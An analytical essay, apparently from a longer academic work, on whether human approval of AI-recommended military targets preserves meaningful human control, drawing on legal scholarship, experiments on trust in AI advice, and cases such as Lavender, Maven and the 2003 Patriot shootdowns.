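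Amoroso and Tamburrini list the people who might answer for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, including its overseers, manufacturers, engineers, programmers and legal reviewers, each of whom could plead a limited role. If the same software only recommends targets, they can all blame the officer who approved the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to act as an "accountability attractor", but only if that person has enough control for a court to blame them justly. An officer who has only 20 seconds and a score on which to base a decision would attract the blame without having that control.

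Shany and Shereshevsky say that responsibility for violations of the law lies outside their argument. But their second reason still relies on responsibility, because they treat the fact that society holds soldiers responsible as evidence that soldiers have real agency. If organisations tend to blame whoever was nearest, being blamed is poor evidence that a soldier had a choice.

They could rely only on criminal courts, which have to prove what the accused knew and intended and are harder to use for scapegoating than an internal inquiry. Or they could drop the comparison and claim only that the officer is able to refuse, whether or not anyone would be right to blame him. The second option is safer, but it leaves them without independent evidence that such a limited ability matters.

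### Approval at speed and the loss of restraint

In December 2023, early in the war in Gaza, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz published *Inhuman-in-the-loop: AI-Targeting and the Erosion of Moral Restraint* on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The title summarizes the objection that a person may still be in the loop while the work wears away their restraint. An officer who approves a strike every 20 seconds has hardly any time to feel reluctant, and after some weeks he may stop feeling reluctant at all.

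Shany and Shereshevsky cite the post when discussing whether such systems can comply with the law, but they do not reply to the point about restraint. They list operators' "moral distancing" among the factors that may have increased civilian deaths in Gaza, along with the software's speed in finding targets and its limited accuracy. They could add that war has always hardened soldiers. After six months in the trenches, an infantryman may feel as little as the officer does but can still decide not to shoot.

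That is a fair defence of the argument from dignity, which requires only that people be able to refuse. It does not support their other argument, that the law of war is humane partly because armies do less harm than it allows. That argument holds only if people hold back in practice. In the invented example from the previous section, soldiers attacked 80 of 100 lawful targets and spared 20. Suppose the same soldiers, now approving recommendations at speed, spare only two. A person has still decided every case, but the soldiers do almost as much harm as the law permits.

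The software may also find many more targets than soldiers would. If it finds 1,000 lawful targets where soldiers would have found 100, and officers mercifully reject a fifth in either case, the army attacks 800 people instead of 80. Shany and Shereshevsky worry about this escalation.

Their post suggests that their arguments against autonomous weapons generally do not apply to decision-support systems. This seems plausible for the argument from dignity. But the argument from restraint still applies quite well, because it concerns how many people an army attacks, and an officer who approves attacks may do little to reduce that number.

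### What the claim leaves open

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that decision-support systems apply the rules of attack at least as well as people do, but they do not claim that the systems are accurate, lawful or accountable. They say the systems' legality depends mostly on their accuracy and reliability, and they leave open whether people can adequately verify the systems' output. An officer's approval could therefore meet their requirement for dignity even if the attack was unlawful and it would be unfair to blame the officer for it.

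This separation of dignity from the other reasons for human control fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme fairly well, although their overall standard is much stricter. In 20 seconds, the officer can hardly act as a fail-safe against the software's errors, and he makes a poor accountability attractor. But he arguably fulfils their third role, the moral agency enactor, which mainly requires that a moral agent, not an artefact, take decisions over life.

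They explain this role using the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that when an autonomous weapon attacks, "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies. When an officer approves the attack, someone does decide. But Sparrow also thinks a decision to kill must be compatible with acknowledging the target as a person, and it is doubtful that an officer can do that when given only a name and a score.

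### Six cases

The choice test can be compared with two other standards. The first is Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, used here as the demanding definition of meaningful human control. The second is the Geneva wording, which requires that people be able in practice to anticipate a weapon's effects and keep them lawful. The Geneva wording covers only autonomous weapons, so for the soldier, the officer and the commander with a list, the table shows what it would imply if it applied to them.

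The cases are as follows:

- A soldier sees an enemy 50 metres away and decides whether to shoot.
- An officer has 20 seconds for each recommended target and sees a name and a score.
- A supervisor watches a weapon that selects crewed vehicles and fires unless she vetoes the attack within five seconds.
- A commander signs a list of 40 recommended targets in the morning, and crews attack them over the course of the day.
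- The loitering drone searches 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes and cannot be recalled.
- An anti-vehicle mine lies under an open road.

| Case | Demanding definition | Geneva wording | Choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier at close range | Meets it | Would meet it | Passes |
| Officer with 20 seconds | Fails | Would fail if his approval is the only check | Passes |
| Supervisor with a short veto | Fails | Depends on the limits set beforehand | Passes, if she notices the attack in time |
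| Commander with a list | Fails | Would depend on the checks behind the list | Depends on whether anyone can still cancel a single strike |
| Loitering drone | Fails | Could meet it over desert, probably not near a town | Fails |
| Landmine | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |

The soldier clearly passes the choice test because he chooses the target himself, can see what he is shooting at and can decide not to fire. He still passes if he has a direct order to shoot, although he may face a court martial for refusing.

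The officer's role falls short of the demanding definition in two ways. Amoroso and Tamburrini normally require a person to choose the targets, but he only approves those a program has selected. They also require that operators receive information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine suggests a target, and a score provides neither. Under the Geneva wording, much would depend on what happened before the recommendation reached him. If analysts had already verified each target, his 20 seconds could be a final check on work they had done properly.

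A quick decision can still meet the demanding definition, because approval can be enough in a structured setting without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, as a weapon that might operate in such a setting. An operator there with clear video of an intruder might need only 20 seconds to tell whether the intruder is surrendering. For the officer with a name and a score, lack of information is probably a bigger problem than lack of time.

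The supervisor's case depends on how many weapons she is watching. If she is watching one, five seconds is long enough to press a button, though perhaps not to understand what she is looking at. If she is watching 30, she may not notice an attack until it is over, and then she fails the choice test as well. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as weapons get faster, supervision may leave only the "illusion" of meaningful control. They add that people trust machines even more when they can only override decisions the machines have already made.

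The Geneva measures are not much stricter on this point. According to the United Nations transcript of the September debate, the ICRC reminded delegates that two of the draft measures, including the one on deactivation, describe what a user "can" do and do not require anyone to do it. The ICRC meant that the measures were already a bare minimum that states should not weaken further. But the wording also means that part of the draft, like Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, concerns an ability that people may never use.

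The commander with the list is the hardest case to classify. If he spends ten minutes on it, he has 15 seconds for each target, which is less than the officer has. He could remove one name, so he passes the choice test at that moment. But Shany and Shereshevsky place the relevant choice during the engagement, and a signature at eight in the morning seems too early for a strike at six in the evening. The choice then falls to the crews, who can refuse but may know only the coordinates. If missiles launch automatically at the times on the list, nobody can spare anyone after the signature. If the software lets the commander accept or reject only the whole list, he cannot spare one target without sparing all 40.

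The mine fails all three tests, but a mine in a fenced and marked field that deactivates itself after a week might meet the wording of the Geneva drafts, which relied on limits to a weapon's targets, area and duration. Amoroso and Tamburrini think such "boxed autonomy" is generally not enough, unless the space and time are so tightly limited that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator. The fenced mine would still fail the choice test, because when a vehicle drives over it, nobody is there to decide whether it should explode.

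### How the tests come apart

The British Brimstone missile can be tightly bounded in advance without anyone choosing the específic target it hits. In one mode, an operator marks out a "kill box", which the missile searches for a target to hit. It cannot loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that the box contains valid targets, or the missile will be wasted. With good intelligence and no civilians nearby, this could well satisfy the Geneva wording, because the operator can anticipate the effects and has limited them in space and time. But once the missile has picked out a vehicle, no one can stop the attack.

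Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the Brimstone's kill-box mode as a borderline case and conclude that it lacks enough human control, because the missile makes the targeting decision. They report that an earlier version, which worked only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had its missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser. The reason was presumably the risk to civilians and not concern for the dignity of Taliban fighters, but the modified missile also passes the choice test.

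Several states want to keep room for control exercised in advance. In the United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, Türkiye says it understands the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, which are less controversial than hunting for targets. In the United Nations transcript of the earlier debate, Bangladesh worried that allowing people to exercise control "indirectly" would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural. The choice test would rule out merely remote involvement, because it requires someone who can still refuse, but a procedural approval would be enough to pass it.

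An army could exploit this by adding a data link to the loitering drone, so that it sends an operator the message "armoured vehicle found" and waits 20 seconds for approval. The drone would then pass the choice test. But if the message contained no picture, the operator would know no more than the commander did at launch, and a school bus that the drone had mistaken for a troop carrier would be in almost as much danger as before. Cutting the search to five minutes instead would probably protect the bus more, because the commander could know much better what is in the area, but the drone would still fail the choice test.

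The two changes benefit different people. Limits on area and time mainly protect civilians, who should never be targets. These limits do little for the crew of an enemy tank in an empty desert, whom the law allows the army to kill at any point in the search. A person who can still decline to fire gives that crew a chance of survival that limits designed only to keep the attack lawful would not, though the chance may be very small when that person has 20 seconds and no picture.

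## What is known about human decisions under these constraints

How much a power to refuse is worth to a target depends on how often and why people use it. Researchers often don't distinguish between an officer who rejects a mistaken recommendation and one who spares a man he accepts as a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on the freedom to spare lawful targets, which experimenters have studied much less than the catching of errors.

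### Catching a machine's errors

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same task for Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study.

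When the AI gave wrong advice about a picture that people could check for themselves, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to the cadets, but they were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if told that the adviser had been extensively tested. In the 2024 study, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew a lot were better at judging when to trust it.

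Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It is based on almost exactly as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total.

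An Australian experiment tested something closer to a decision to kill. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The cadets controlled a crosshair with a mouse and had about 20 seconds to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had on-screen labels like those of an AI system that identifies objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions.

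Such labels may still have an effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same research, that the cadets knew the labels might be wrong and may have decided to ignore them. The researchers also blurred the clips for a second round to make the labels more useful, but only 27 cadets took part. For a man with a rifle in one set of blurred clips, their model estimates that cadets decided correctly 87 per cent of the time with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. The sample was too small to show whether this odd difference was more than chance.

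*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports much more worrying results, although they are older and come from civilians. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people briefly saw eight pictures marked as friend or foe and had to decide quickly whether to kill particular targets in a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave a random second opinion. According to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices were right only about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

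Carelessness does not seem to explain this, because the researchers had shown the participants pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people. The Engineer reports that two-thirds of the participants let the AI influence their decisions even though they knew it was fallible.

What people could check probably explains much of the difference in results. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft in the easier pictures with a guide, and the Australians could watch the man themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of some pictures. The approving officer who sees a name and a score is worse off than any of them, because he has no impression of his own to compare with the software's output. He may therefore defer more than the cadets did, even with the same training.

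Two other earlier studies examine situations less like the approving officer's. Whyte's *Learning to Trust Skynet* (2023) concerns reliance on AI in cyber operations, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) draws on national security experts to study AI in international crises. Both may help explain when officials trust a machine, but neither examines whether someone looking at a lawful human target would let the target live.

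### Approving or refusing a strike

The experimental study that bears most directly on decision-support systems is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a targeting system used in combat and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The key question, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, is whether people defer more to intelligence from an AI than from human analysts.

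*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), presents this as strong evidence of algorithm aversion and contrasts it with widespread fears of automation bias.

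This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically approve whatever software recommends, and it comes from a large sample in an army that has used such systems in war. But Shereshevsky himself warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. People who know they are in an experiment may take more care than they would in the fifth hour of a shift, when nobody is studying them and their commander wants more targets.

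It is also unclear why participants refused strikes. They might have doubted that the target was genuine, or thought the harm to civilians excessive and therefore unlawful. Or they might have accepted that the strike was lawful and still not wanted to carry it out. The effect of more detailed information suggests that doubt about the source mattered. If so, an army that gave its officers better explanations would improve their judgement and get fewer refusals.

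### Where mercy would appear in the results

The Australian researchers scored any failure to shoot an armed stranger as an error. A cadet who recognised the threat but spared the man would have received the same score as one who mistook the man's rifle for a camera. In the other experiments too, a merciful refusal would either not show up in the results or be indistinguishable from something else.

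| Experiment | What participants decided | How a merciful refusal would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile | It could not, because nobody decided whether to attack |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Whether to shoot a stranger | As an error |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Whether to kill a target marked earlier as friend or foe | Like a belief that the target was a friend |
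| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Like distrust of the information or concern for civilians |

None of these experiments isolates cases in which participants refuse to fire at a target they accept as lawful. The Australian results may include such refusals, since the researchers estimate from their model that about 6 per cent of cadets did not fire at a man in uniform with a rifle, even in the clear clips. But those cadets may not have noticed the rifle or may have reacted too slowly. They also had a strong reason to shoot, because the man threatened their comrades, whereas the soldiers in Walzer's stories spared enemies who were doing nothing dangerous at the time.

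The model by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggests that, in the clear clips, about 68 per cent of cadets would fire at a man in uniform who was holding an unusually shaped camera. If anything, the cadets were too ready to shoot, although the researchers infer from their results that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger.

A better test would remove the other reasons for refusing. Researchers could tell participants that the target is certainly an enemy soldier, that no civilian is nearby, that the strike is lawful and that nobody will punish a refusal. Some participants would see only a name and a score, while others would watch the target washing his clothes or helping a friend. If only the second group refused, it would suggest that the formal power to refuse does little by itself and that people need to see something of the person they might spare. If neither group refused, it would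 suggest that the target has very little chance of being spared. That result would not refute the claim that the power matters, since Shany and Shereshevsky think the ability to choose is enough.

### Lavender and the claim of 20 seconds

The best-known field case is Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published testimony from unnamed intelligence officers, who said the system marked people as suspected militants and that they approved its recommendations with hardly any checks. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served only as a "rubber stamp". According to the magazine, officers mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

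+972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. With an error rate of one in ten, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. Both calculations assume that the alleged review time and error rate applied to the whole list, which +972's sources did not establish.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' testimony, quotes the military's denial that it uses any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, think the claim that operators had only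 seconds was likely incorrect. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept.

Both sides agree that the system exists and that it combines intelligence about people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the accounts partly compatible and says the crucial issue is what happens after the software's initial analysis, in particular whether analysts examine a target before passing it on for attack. On this point, anonymous officers and the military have given the public conflicting accounts. The officers could know what they did themselves, but perhaps not what every other unit did. The military knows its own procedures but has an interest in denying that it ignored them.

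Later reporting has not settled the matter. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated strikes that had apparently killed civilians, including members of one family, because of Lavender. It quotes David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cyber security, who said that Israel was not using people to validate its targets. Kovar has contracts with the US Department of Defense, so his opinion is an outsider's.

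Even a complete record of the time officers spent on each target would mostly show how carefully they looked for errors. Checking that a target is male is a crude way to catch errors, and a longer check might have caught more. The record would not show whether any officer spared a man after confirming that he was a militant. Investigators would need the officers' reasons for rejecting targets to learn that, and an officer has little incentive to record that he took pity on an enemy.

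Commanders may also have made the most important choices before an officer saw any name. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* emphasizes their decisions about how many civilians a strike could kill. The NZ Herald reported that the human rights group Breaking the Silence put the accepted number at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, while a former legal adviser to the military said it had been one for a high-level target in 2014. The Israeli military says its assessments comply with the law. If the testimony is right, people did exercise choice in Gaza, but they used it to permit more harm. This weakens the argument that human freedom produces restraint, though not the narrower claim that someone could have refused.

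### The Maven system and the war with Iran

The United States has a better documented system but has revealed little about individual decisions. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used it to do with 20 people work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The paper also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could reduce the time some processes take from hours or days to seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the system helped American forces attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short period.

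Cooper's statement is good evidence of American policy, but it does not show how much time an officer had to consider a target in Iran or how often anyone declined one. A faster process could give that officer more time if software did the routine work and commanders left the number of strikes unchanged. Commanders seem more likely to use at least some of the time saved to attack more targets.

Shereshevsky imagines a case in which human analysts would find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. To keep the number of attacks at 100, officers would have to refuse more than 99 per cent of the system's recommendations. No experiment described here suggests that people refuse lawful targets at close to that rate. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his concern about scale is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause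 much less destruction without such systems.

### Two Patriot shootdowns and Flight 655

Human supervision failed in a simpler way during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, that their training had not prepared them well for false alarms, and that the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

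On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, again after mistaking an aircraft for a missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the unit's launchers were set to fire automatically. When the crew made them ready, the launchers fired, although nobody had given the order. If this is right, the crew had lost even their formal power to refuse, because they did not realise that making the launchers ready would start an attack. In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended more human involvement.

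These shootdowns are well documented and clearly show people failing to catch a machine's errors. They are not evidence about mercy, since the crews who fired believed they were defending themselves against missiles, which have nobody on board to spare. They do raise a difficulty for the choice argument, because the Tornado crew's lives depended on people who had a minute to hold fire and did not know anyone was inside the target.

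People can also make a fatal mistake by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, refusing to follow a machine is not always a sign of healthy human control.

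### Soldiers who hold their fire

Outside the laboratory, the most famous evidence that people decline to kill lawful targets comes from the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that on average about 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in an action, and at most about 25 per cent in the best companies. He said the figures came from group interviews with soldiers shortly after they fought. He believed that the ordinary person has a deep resistance to killing, and later writers have often repeated his figures as proof of it.

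Historians have good reasons to distrust Marshall's figures. Roger Spiller showed in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the statistics he would have needed. John Westover, who assisted Marshall at many of the interviews, could not remember him asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the same war and found little support for the idea that most soldiers failed to shoot.

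This does not prove that every soldier fired. Some evidently did not, and Marshall may have formed a real impression from his interviews and attached false numbers to it. But even accurate numbers would not show how many soldiers were sparing a lawful target, because Marshall's figures combine reluctance to kill with other reasons for not firing. A man in a foxhole may hold his fire because he is terrified, cannot see an enemy, wants to save ammunition or fears giving away his position.

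Firmer evidence comes from the trenches of the First World War. The sociologist Tony Ashworth used diaries, memoirs and veterans' accounts to describe a "live and let live" system, in which opposing soldiers on quiet parts of the Western Front avoided killing each other. Some shelled the same empty spot at the same time every day so that the enemy could stay away. These men knew they were facing enemy soldiers whom they were allowed to attack, but they repeatedly refrained, often against their generals' wishes.

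Self-interest explains much of this restraint, because a unit that left the enemy alone could expect the same in return. The restraint also took time to develop, between men who stayed opposite each other long enough to learn one another's habits. The officer approving names on a screen has no such relationship with the people on his list. If he spares one of them, that man will probably never know and cannot return the favour.
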